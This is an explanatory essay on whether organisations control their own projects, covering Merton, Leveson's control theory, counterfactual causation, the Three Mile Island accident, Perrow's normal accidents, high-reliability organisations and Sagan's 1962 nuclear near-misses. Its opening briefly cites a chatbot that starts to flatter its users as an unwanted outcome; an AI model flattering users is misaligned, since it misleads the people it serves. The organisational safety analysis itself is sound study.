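# Do engineering organisations control their own projects? Accidents, overruns and the steering of AI systems

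## What it means for an organisation to control a project

Large organisations build nuclear reactors, airliners, trading systems and AI models by dividing the work among hundreds or thousands of people. They often get results that none of those people wanted, such as a reactor core that melts, a government website that fails on its first day, or a chatbot that starts to flatter its users. Sociologists have studied such outcomes since the 1930s, and safety engineers joined them later. These researchers disagree about whether the structure of the system produces such outcomes or an institution that could have prevented them fails to do so.

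According to the structural explanation, an outcome results from a system's design, the dependencies between its parts and the incentives on the people who run it, whatever its managers intend. Replacing those people changes little, because other competent people in the same positions would mostly have done the same. The sociologist Charles Perrow, for example, argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned and too fast for anyone to step in.

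According to the institutional explanation, the rules, roles, oversight and decisions inside an organisation determine the outcome, and different ones could have changed it. Supporters point to organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents, and they attribute this record to the way those organisations work.

Neither explanation requires deliberate wrongdoing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the structural view to AI companies and contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the gain from breaking a safety norm and knowingly break it. An institutional failure can also be innocent, such as when two departments each believe that the other is checking.

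The two views overlap. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams with the authority to halt a release, beyond the reach of managers under pressure to ship. Such teams would help only if institutions can change the outcomes that structure would otherwise produce. Structure is also partly a choice, because engineers usually decide how tightly to couple the parts of a design, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They also ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or a falling number of crashes proves his critics right. Outcomes alone cannot settle that question, so the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

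### Merton's five sources of surprise

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made an early systematic study of why people who act with a purpose so often bring about something other than what they intended. He found five reasons.

The first source is ignorance. People cannot know everything that bears on an action, and finding out takes time they may not have. A town that dams a river will not survey every well downstream beforehand. The second is error, which includes the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A builder might reuse a type of foundation that held on clay and find that it sinks on sand. Merton called the third the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. An example is a manager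 who cancels the last test in order to open on Monday.

Merton's fourth source is basic values. A person may feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences, which may then undermine the value itself. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, the hard work and thrift of the Protestant ethic produced wealth, which eroded the ethic's asceticism. His last source is the self-defeating prediction. Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers helped spur them to organise, and their organisations slowed the trend he had described.

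Ignorance and many errors are failures of knowledge that more care might not have prevented, but the manager who cancels the test could have looked further and chose not to. Merton's list therefore does not fully support either explanation. Barkett and colleagues cite him for the claim that purposive action "inevitably" has consequences that run counter to its objectives, which is stronger than what he wrote. He warned against equating unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones, and he declined to conclude that planning must fail.

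Surprise also differs from loss of control. An organisation that notices an unexpected result early and can respond to it may still achieve its goal.

### The conditions for control

An organisation controls, or steers, a project when it has a goal, can see departures from it, and can correct them before they do harm. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out a more exact version with four conditions from control theory. The controller must have a goal, be able to act on the system, be able to observe what the system is doing, and have a model of the system's present state and of how actions change that state.

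A thermostat with a target of 21 degrees meets all four, and it fails if it loses any one:

- Erase the target, and no reading counts as too hot or too cold. The device has nothing to correct.
- Cut the wire to the heater, and the thermostat registers the cold but cannot act on it.
- Connect it by mistake to an air conditioner, and its model is wrong. It treats "on" as the way to warm the room, so the colder the room gets, the longer it cools.
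- Mount the thermometer above a radiator, and it reads 24 degrees while the people by the window shiver.

Even with all four in place, control can fail because of delay. Suppose a heater warms a room by 4 degrees an hour, the room loses 2 degrees an hour when the heater is off, and the thermometer takes a reading every two hours. A reading of 20 switches the heater on, and by the next reading the room has reached 28. The heater then switches off, and the room takes four hours to cool back to 20. The temperature keeps swinging between 20 and 28, although every reading is accurate and every command is right for its reading. *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes three kinds of lag: the actuator may respond late to a command, the process may respond late to the actuator, and the sensor may report only at intervals.

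All of this applies to organisations too, with some adjustments. An organisation has several goals for a project, such as meeting a budget, a deadline and a safety limit, and these often conflict. Leveson and colleagues stress that policies, procedures and shared values shape what people do, as well as orders, so control does not imply a military chain of command. The lags can also be very long. An industry standard can take years to write, and the technology it covers may have changed by then.

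The usual way to reduce delay is to let people lower down decide, because they get the information sooner. But they may not see how their decisions will combine with those made elsewhere. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its car-deck doors open, its captain believed that they were shut. Separate decisions about the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable contributed to his mistake. Each could look correct to the people who made it, but none of them saw the combined effect.

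The model condition is the easiest to overlook. The United States lost a Milstar military satellite in a launch failure caused by a typing error in a file the rocket used to orient itself. Each group of developers thought that another group was testing the software with the real file, but nobody was, so their picture of the testing was false even though the tests they did run may have been sound. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. The landing legs normally gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, and the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Checking each part separately would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in how the parts interacted.

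*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means roughly that its structure mirrors the system's. The theorem covers only such ideal regulators, so it does not show that a manager needs a complete model to keep a project roughly on course. In practice, the model a manager needs depends on the job. The head of an oil company knows far less about any one refinery than the refinery's manager does, but needs a wider view of all the refineries.

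### Decisions are causes too

Events in a project can follow from one another by cause and effect and still be under someone's control, although people sometimes suggest otherwise after a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of theories that define causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". On these theories, if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way changes the second. A manager's decision to postpone maintenance is a cause in this sense, just as a corroded pipe is. An organisation that controls a project can change some of the causes of what happens in it.

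People cannot manipulate every cause. Friction between continental plates causes earthquakes, for example, but no one can move the plates. Later theorists, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, therefore defined causes without reference to human action. They used the idea of an intervention, which is a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. This idea helps to distinguish causes from warning signs. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure produces both, so resetting the dial will not prevent the storm. Similarly, a shortage of engineers may cause both late progress reports and a project's eventual collapse, in which case ordering staff to report on time would improve the reports but would not save the project.

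### The counterfactual test

When a project fails, we should therefore ask whether a different decision, based on information the organisation already had, would have changed the outcome. This is a narrower question than whether the project's course had causes.

This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if something had been different. Many philosophers explain causation itself this way. In the simplest version, "A caused B" means that B would not have happened without A. The test also requires that someone had the power to make the other decision, and that the information supporting it was already somewhere in the organisation. People who know the outcome can nearly always name an act that would have prevented it, and they tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. The second requirement guards against this tendency, known as hindsight bias.

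More than one decision can pass this test. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had typed "R" into the flight computer for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer matched the letter to a different beacon, near Bogotá. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson lists seven explanations, from the crew's failure to check the entry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and argues that each fully accounts for the sequence of events. The crew, the airline and the suppliers of the charts might each have saved the aircraft by acting differently. The choice of one explanation as the "root cause" mainly reflects where the investigator stopped looking, and a finding against the crew does not clear anyone else.

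Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, raised a deeper difficulty in 1997. In his view, many people responding to constant demand to produce more at lower cost create the conditions for an accident over years, until an ordinary slip triggers it. If that slip were prevented, another would very likely trigger the accident later. If he is right, the test can fail for every individual act. Philosophers call a closely related problem preemption, where a second cause would have produced the effect if the first had not. David Lewis, who gave the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973, later proposed a fairly radical revision of it because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

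Part of the answer is to say which outcome is meant. "This accident, on this night" and "an accident of this kind, sooner or later" are different results, and different decisions would have prevented them. Four questions keep the two apart, and they can be put to any case:

1. What did the organisation intend?
2. What happened?
3. Who knew what, and when?
4. Which decision, open to someone at the time, would have changed the result?

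In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The company and its Indian subsidiary intended to run the plant more cheaply. During a pipe-washing operation, a worker left out a slip disk, a plate that blocks off a pipe, and the release followed. Managers knew that the plant had lost its refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut its workforce, because they had made those decisions themselves. A similar leak had occurred the year before without catastrophic results.

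The fourth question has two answers. Inserting the disk would have prevented the release that night. Leveson holds that something else would then have triggered an accident, given the state of the plant, and the earlier leak is some evidence for her view because it shows that triggers kept occurring. Other decisions could still have mattered, since keeping the refrigeration running, or stopping production until the safety equipment worked, might have protected the plant against many triggers at once. The structural explanation fits the worker's act well, but the institutional explanation may still fit what happened several levels above him.

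Even there the test is hard to apply. In Leveson's account, the plant's safety margin shrank through a series of small decisions, none of which was a decision to run a dangerous plant. The fourth question then has to be about a standing rule, such as one that stops production whenever a safety system is out of service. Answering it means guessing how managers under the same pressure to save money would have applied the rule.

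## Three Mile Island, 1979: was the accident built into the system?

Charles Perrow developed his theory of inevitable accidents after studying one accident, the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The same accident provides some of the best evidence against it. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reconstructed the early events almost second by second (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

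### How the core lost its water

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core, where it picked up heat, and then through two steam generators, where it passed the heat to a separate supply called feedwater. The feedwater boiled, and the steam drove a turbine. High pressure kept the water in the core circuit from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser maintained that pressure with a cushion of steam above the water, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far.

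At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The water circulating through the core could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, so the core still needed water.

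The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open, and nothing on the panel showed its actual position. A hot drain pipe below the valve might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so a high temperature there was no longer a clear sign that it was stuck open.

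Emergency feedwater pumps had started by this time, but workers had left a valve closed on each of their two lines, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. The President's Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion.

About two minutes in, the pressure had fallen far enough for a second emergency system, high pressure injection, to start automatically and pump water into the core circuit. The falling pressure suggested a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which suggested that the circuit had too much water. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser. They had been trained to avoid "going solid", which happens when water fills the pressuriser and squeezes out the steam cushion. Without that cushion, a small change in temperature can cause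 a damaging jump in pressure. About two and a half minutes after the injection began, an operator shut off one of its pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The pressuriser was filling because of the leak. Its open valve was at the top, so water flowed towards the valve, and steam forming in the core pushed more water into it.

At 5:14 a.m. the operators switched off two of the four main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly because steam had mixed with the water. At 5:41 they switched off the other two. Water stopped circulating and the top of the core boiled dry. At 6:22 the staff closed a backup valve on the relief line, which ended the leak, but they did not resume full injection for almost another hour. That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned and caused a spike in pressure. One operator later testified that they had "kind of wrote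 off" the spike as a possible instrument fault. The staff restored steady cooling at 7:50 p.m.

About half of the core had melted, but engineers established this only years later, when they could inspect the inside of the vessel. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries.

### What Perrow meant by "normal"

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until the President's Commission asked for his help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He wrote a paper for the commission but then rejected its main conclusion, that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The commission had also found many faults in the equipment, training and regulation. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*,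 2019).

Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, distinguishes normal accidents from "discrete" ones. In a discrete accident, a part breaks or a person slips, the backups respond as planned, and someone can fix the fault afterwards. If a pump fails, for example, the spare takes over and a mechanic can replace the first pump. In a normal accident, several failures, each of which may be trivial by itself, combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they arise from the ordinary properties of the system, though they can still be rare.

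The number of broken parts does not determine the type of accident. In the 1984 book, Perrow treated a chain of several failures as a component failure accident if designers could have anticipated the sequence. A single fault can start a normal accident if it leads to events that nobody imagined.

Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, called Three Mile Island a discrete accident. It said that one valve had failed and the operators had not used the means the plant had to deal with it. Perrow answered with a much longer list of faults. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off. The printer that logged the plant's data jammed and fell more than an hour behind. One backup system for cooling the reactor leaked so badly that a supervisor did not trust it, and he vented radioactive gas instead. Some of Perrow's details were wrong. For example, he wrote that three emergency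 feedwater pumps were out of service, but the inquiry found them running behind closed valves. His general picture of a plant with many small faults still holds.

Perrow argued mainly that the operators could not tell what was happening in the core. They explained each odd reading by something familiar, such as a faulty gauge, because instruments did sometimes fail and the operators had been trained only for accidents the designers had anticipated. Cutting the injection became an "error" only once somebody knew the state of the core. He added that investigators never credit operators when breaking a procedure works.

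### Two properties and one dilemma

In the 1981 article, Perrow treated highly interactive systems and tightly coupled ones as the same thing. In the book, he separated the two properties and argued that normal accidents come from having both.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a linear system, effects follow an expected and visible sequence. If a machine halfway along an assembly line stops, for example, the people on either side can see where the trouble is. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the leak raised the reading on the gauge that operators used to judge whether there was enough water.

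A system is tightly coupled when one event follows another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because a student who misses a course this year can usually take it next year. Many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled, according to *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency.

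Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of the two properties. The table gives one example for each cell, with the form of management he thought it required.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: centralised | Nuclear power plants: both at once, which he thought impossible |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly-line manufacturing: either will do | Universities: decentralised |

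A complex system needs decentralised management because nobody can write instructions for an interaction that nobody has foreseen. The people closest to the trouble have to investigate it and act on what they find. A tightly coupled system needs centralised management because there is no time for discussion, and an action in one part immediately changes the situation in another. Staff must therefore carry out set responses without question. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and the two requirements "cannot be readily resolved", according to a *Book Review* of Perrow's work. If Perrow is right, no reorganisation will make such a plant safe, because any change that helps staff manage one property makes the other harder to manage.

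The accident offers some support for this. The operators were free to cut the injection, and a rigid rule against doing so would have protected the core. Finding the stuck valve, however, required someone to doubt the control panel and look for another explanation. But because these were different tasks, a plant could impose a fixed rule for the injection pumps and leave its staff free to investigate everything else. The rule would also give them more time to investigate. Researchers who study organisations with long safety records later argued that some of these organisations do combine the two forms of management.

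### How fast the possible interactions multiply

Perrow also argued that the possible combinations of failures grow much faster than the plant does, so nobody can train for them all. The simplest combination is a pair of parts. Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. Checking that many at one a minute, day and night, would take almost a year. The same 1,000 parts form about 166 million groups of three, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved more than three faults.

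This arithmetic shows that engineers cannot test every combination in a large system, but not that an accident is likely. Most pairs of parts in a plant cannot affect each other, and most of those that can will never fail together or will do no harm if they do. To estimate the chance of an accident from the number of combinations, one would also need to know how many are dangerous and how often those occur.

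Design also changes the number of pairs that can interact. Suppose engineers divide the 1,000 parts into 100 sealed units of ten, so that a part can affect only its own unit, and units affect one another only as wholes. There are then 4,500 pairs of parts within units and 4,950 pairs of units. The total of 9,450 is less than 2 per cent of the original number. A single safeguard can also cover many combinations of failures. The core stays cool as long as the pumps replace enough of the lost water, whatever caused the loss, and the high pressure injection at Three Mile Island was there to replace it.

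Perrow would reply that safeguards are parts too, and add new interactions. Leveson and colleagues agree that this is a weakness of backup equipment, but they point out that engineers have other methods. For example, engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, which may make the system simpler.

### The rehearsal at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, before the core was damaged.

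Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and saw the danger. Bert Dunn's sworn deposition, in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, dates Kelly's first memo to 1 November 1977. Kelly proposed that the company send its customers guidance on the injection system. According to Devanney's newsletter article *A Little Background*, Frank Walters, who worked in the part of the company that dealt with customers, wrote back that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing.

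In February 1978 Dunn, who was responsible for emergency core cooling, proposed that operators should stop the injection only if a separate low-pressure system had steadily supplied more water than the injection could for about ten minutes, or if the pressure had returned to its normal operating level and the water was no hotter than usual. "I believe this is a very serious matter", he wrote in a memo that the staff of the President's Commission reprinted. He copied it to ten colleagues.

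The proposal then stalled. Some engineers feared it would make the pressuriser go solid, and the question went to a manager named Karrasch. He said he had passed it to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it. Months later, as Perrow tells it, Walters met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked for an answer. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. Walters could not tell whether Karrasch meant there was no danger of the pressuriser going solid or no danger of uncovering the core. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning to its customers soon after the accident at Three Mile Island.

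The President's Commission's report supports the main points of this story. It found that a senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks" 13 months before the accident, and that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding it. Perrow's details are less reliable. He puts Kelly's memo 19 months before the accident, but the interval was just under 17 months. He also says a Mr Novack pressed Karrasch for an answer, but the exhibit list from the inquiry's hearing, also in the NRC's files, includes a memo to Karrasch from a manager named Hallman.

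An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had also described how a rising pressuriser level could lead operators to cut the injection while the core lost water. Perrow reports that Babcock & Wilcox received the engineer's analysis in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. An official at the NRC raised the same risk in January 1978. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the President's Commission found that the company had not told its customers.

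### Hopkins's reply

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) used this history to challenge Perrow's theory. He argues that failures of management, especially in passing on information, explain a wide variety of major accidents, while Perrow's theory explains few. Three Mile Island is the leading example of those few, but Hopkins argues that bad management explains even this accident better. He also observes that Perrow wanted to avoid blaming front-line operators, and that an explanation based on management does this equally well.

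Perrow had anticipated much of this. He regarded "failure of communication" as a catch-all explanation that investigators use after every disaster. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the one that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight. He thought that Karrasch had given the memo a low priority, behind other work that the NRC's new safety standards required of his office, and that everyone at Babcock & Wilcox had done what they were supposed to do. He also doubted that the memo would have helped, because the operators did not know they were losing coolant and so would not have known that the instruction applied to them.

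The argument about the volume of warnings applies poorly to this warning, though it is a reasonable caution against hindsight in general. The responsible engineer called the matter very serious at the time, after a real event with the same type of valve and the same response from the operators, and he proposed a specific remedy. The NRC also did not accept that everyone had done what they should. Its *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) told Babcock & Wilcox that it appeared to have broken a rule requiring suppliers to have procedures for evaluating such problems or informing their customers.

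Perrow's case for doubting the memo's usefulness is even weaker. He says the training department had assured Dunn and Kelly that operators already had instructions not to cut the injection during a loss of coolant. Those instructions help only people who know they are losing coolant. Dunn's rule depended on pressure, temperature and flow, which the operators could read without knowing what had gone wrong. At Three Mile Island the pressure was far below normal when they cut the injection, so under Dunn's rule they would have left it running.

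Perrow's best evidence on this point comes from another plant, where staff followed the new instructions a few months after the accident. The result was dangerous, and the instructions were changed back towards the old ones. The engineers who had worried about going solid therefore had reason to, and no simple rule was safe in every situation. Even so, a rule that carried some risk could have saved the core at Three Mile Island.

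The accident at Three Mile Island therefore passes the counterfactual test, because a different decision, based on information that Babcock & Wilcox already had, would probably have prevented it. The people running the plant could not have made that decision, because their employer, Metropolitan Edison, did not have the warning. In Leveson's terms, the operators could act on the plant but had a wrong model of it, and the people who could have corrected that model worked for Babcock & Wilcox.

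It is harder to say whether a similar accident would have happened anyway. The President's Commission thought an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", which resembles Perrow's view. But its reasons were poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and it recommended changes to all of them. Perrow thought such changes would reduce the number of discrete accidents, but that normal accidents would still happen.

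### Could any evidence count against the theory?

Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in the American nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, and predicted about 16 more in the next five years. The forecast is less exact than it looks, because whoever counts has to decide what qualifies as a near accident.

Core melts are easier to count, and no American power reactor has had another since 1979, in roughly 4,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The record is encouraging, but it cannot refute a claim that such accidents will happen eventually. If each reactor independently had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of a core melt every year, there would still be a 5 per cent probability of none in 4,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 95 such reactors would have a core melt about every 14 years on average.

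Comparing industries should be a quicker way to test Perrow's theory, since those that are both complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents than others. Leveson and colleagues object that they do not. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in this category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which is lower on his chart, has a long record of deaths. Perrow's defenders can reply that his theory covers only accidents caused by unforeseen interactions, which excludes a collapsed mine roof.

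The ratings are a more serious problem. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote to his book, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He called this a "possible circularity". If he rated an industry as simple because it had few accidents, its safety record cannot confirm that simple systems are safe. Bakeries, for example, transform materials, which he considered a mark of high-risk systems, but he explained their safety by saying that their interactions are linear. Leveson and colleagues argue more simply that bakeries are safe because they contain nothing likely to explode or poison a town.

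Perrow also rated whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. According to his own article, the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. The company had accepted this tight coupling partly because it let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money. After the accident, it made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, so that the plant relied less on the relief valve. The coupling at Three Mile Island was therefore at least partly a commercial choice, and the manufacturer could reverse some of it within months.

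In a fair test, researchers would rate plants by their engineering before looking at their accident records, and would compare only plants with similar hazards. Frederick Wolf later tried something similar with oil refineries. Researchers would also need to agree in advance on what counts as a normal accident, which may be harder, since Perrow and Hopkins disagreed about whether Three Mile Island was one.

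## Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons: hazardous systems that rarely fail

Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled system needs centralised and decentralised management at once, and that no organisation can provide both. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to provide both. They chose an electricity grid, the air traffic control system and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, because all three did dangerous work and almost never failed badly. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations, meaning organisations that run hazardous systems with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from the hazards.

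### Flight operations at sea

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on long stays aboard aircraft carriers. The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, as the crews trained off California and then crossed the Pacific. Roberts also watched a new carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*, on its first sea trials. The researchers talked to sailors of every rank. They had not yet compared the carriers much with other organisations.

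One officer asked the researchers to picture San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Aircraft take off and land at the same time, at half the usual intervals, and crews refuel them among live bombs with the engines running. Even parking is difficult. One researcher tried it on the model the crew uses for planning and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft into the sea.

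A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier stops by catching a cable on the deck with a hook under the aircraft's tail. Four engines below deck brake the cables, and sailors must set each engine for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Too high a setting can tear off the hook, and too low a setting can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. On a busy day the crew makes 600 to 1,000 settings.

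The engines are in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand, so a slip by one team does not spread to the others. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen in, and crew at two other stations repeat the settings. By April 1987 pilots had made 250,000 of these landings on the *Enterprise*. The landings took about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Senior sailors recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over 20 years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million settings.

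The estimate is plausible. A crew makes 30,000 to 40,000 settings on a deployment, so if a dozen carriers each deployed every 18 months, the fleet would make five or six million in 20 years. But the count of errors comes from memory. The Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody can say how often the checks saved an aircraft and how often the sailors had set the engines correctly to begin with.

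The carriers did this with inexperienced people. Almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues came to credit this turnover with part of the carriers' success, though they had expected it to be a weakness. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, new officers questioned old habits, and long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship, much of it never written down. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one ship's preparation, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks visibly rose.

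Authority also worked differently from what the researchers expected of a military organisation. Even the most junior sailor on the deck had a duty to suspend flying on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right. Officers from different units argued over the next day's flying plan until they settled it, and appealed to a senior officer only if they could not agree.

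The group's answer to Perrow is that the ship kept a steep chain of command and strict procedures, but the crew changed how it made decisions when the task changed.

### Five principles

In 1999 the organisational researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies and identified five habits. Weick and Sutcliffe described these for managers in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

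1. Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small error as a possible symptom of something larger, and report it promptly. The Navy's flying manuals are largely a collection of past errors, rewritten as rules against repeating them.
2. Reluctance to simplify: people distrust the convenient explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island did the opposite when they put a spike in pressure down to a faulty instrument.
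3. Sensitivity to operations: people keep track of what is happening now, as well as what the plan requires. Experienced sailors follow several radio channels during a landing and react at once to anything unusual.
4. Commitment to resilience: people prepare to recover from errors they have failed to prevent. Carrier crews rehearse the loss of officers on the bridge, and most officers can take over several jobs besides their own.
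5. Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the runway can stop the next landing, even if an admiral is waiting for the aircraft.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker than it looks. Bourrier (2011) points out that the Berkeley group decided which organisations were highly reliable before the research began. Even if nine in ten safe organisations rehearse emergencies, we can't tell whether rehearsing helps without knowing how many unsafe ones do the same. Leveson and colleagues make this objection and add that a habit that works on a carrier may not work elsewhere.

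The "high reliability" label is also easy to withdraw after an accident. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* struck a Japanese ship while surfacing off Hawaii. Two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions had not done so. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, described the submarine as having gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organisation can lose its reliability that quickly, its past record gives little assurance that it will be reliable tomorrow. And if researchers remove the label whenever an accident happens, no accident can count against the theory. Perrow's ratings of industries were circular in a similar way.

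Good performance on the flight deck also does not show that the whole ship is well run. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the units the Berkeley group studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. The *Enterprise* ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually held separately, had contributed. Roberts thought that the navigation bridge, where the rules were more formal, would have benefited from the freedom to speak up that people had on the flight deck.

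### Sagan's test: nuclear weapons in 1962

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He began with fairly optimistic assumptions, including that redundancy protected the weapons adequately and that organisations learn by trial and error. If good organisation could prevent serious accidents anywhere, it should have done so with nuclear weapons. Political leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the armed forces had ample money and could train and discipline their staff more strictly than any company could.

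Sagan nevertheless found a series of near-accidents. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States put its forces on alert after discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and fired at it, and the base raised its sabotage alarm. The alarm also alerted other bases in case they were about to be attacked too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the alarm for nuclear war instead, according to Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, and pilots boarded nuclear-armed interceptors. The Air Force had brought the field into use in a hurry, and it had no control tower, according to War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War*. A commander who realised the mistake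 had to drive on to the runway to stop the aircraft.

The alarm intended to protect the weapons almost sent them into the air. The risk of world war was probably smaller than the title of NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* suggests, because the interceptors were meant to destroy incoming bombers and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The more immediate danger was a nuclear explosion over North America. Each aircraft had only one pilot, and Sagan told Racket that only that pilot's determination and training could prevent the weapon's use.

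A day later, political control failed. An Atlas intercontinental missile was ready for a test flight at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California while crews fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, the base launched the test missile over the Pacific as scheduled. It carried no warhead, but leaders in Washington did not know about the launch, because it had been approved before the crisis and nobody had withdrawn the approval. The alert, meant to deter a Soviet attack, made a routine test look more like the start of an American attack. Michael Krepon, who retells Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), notes that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time.

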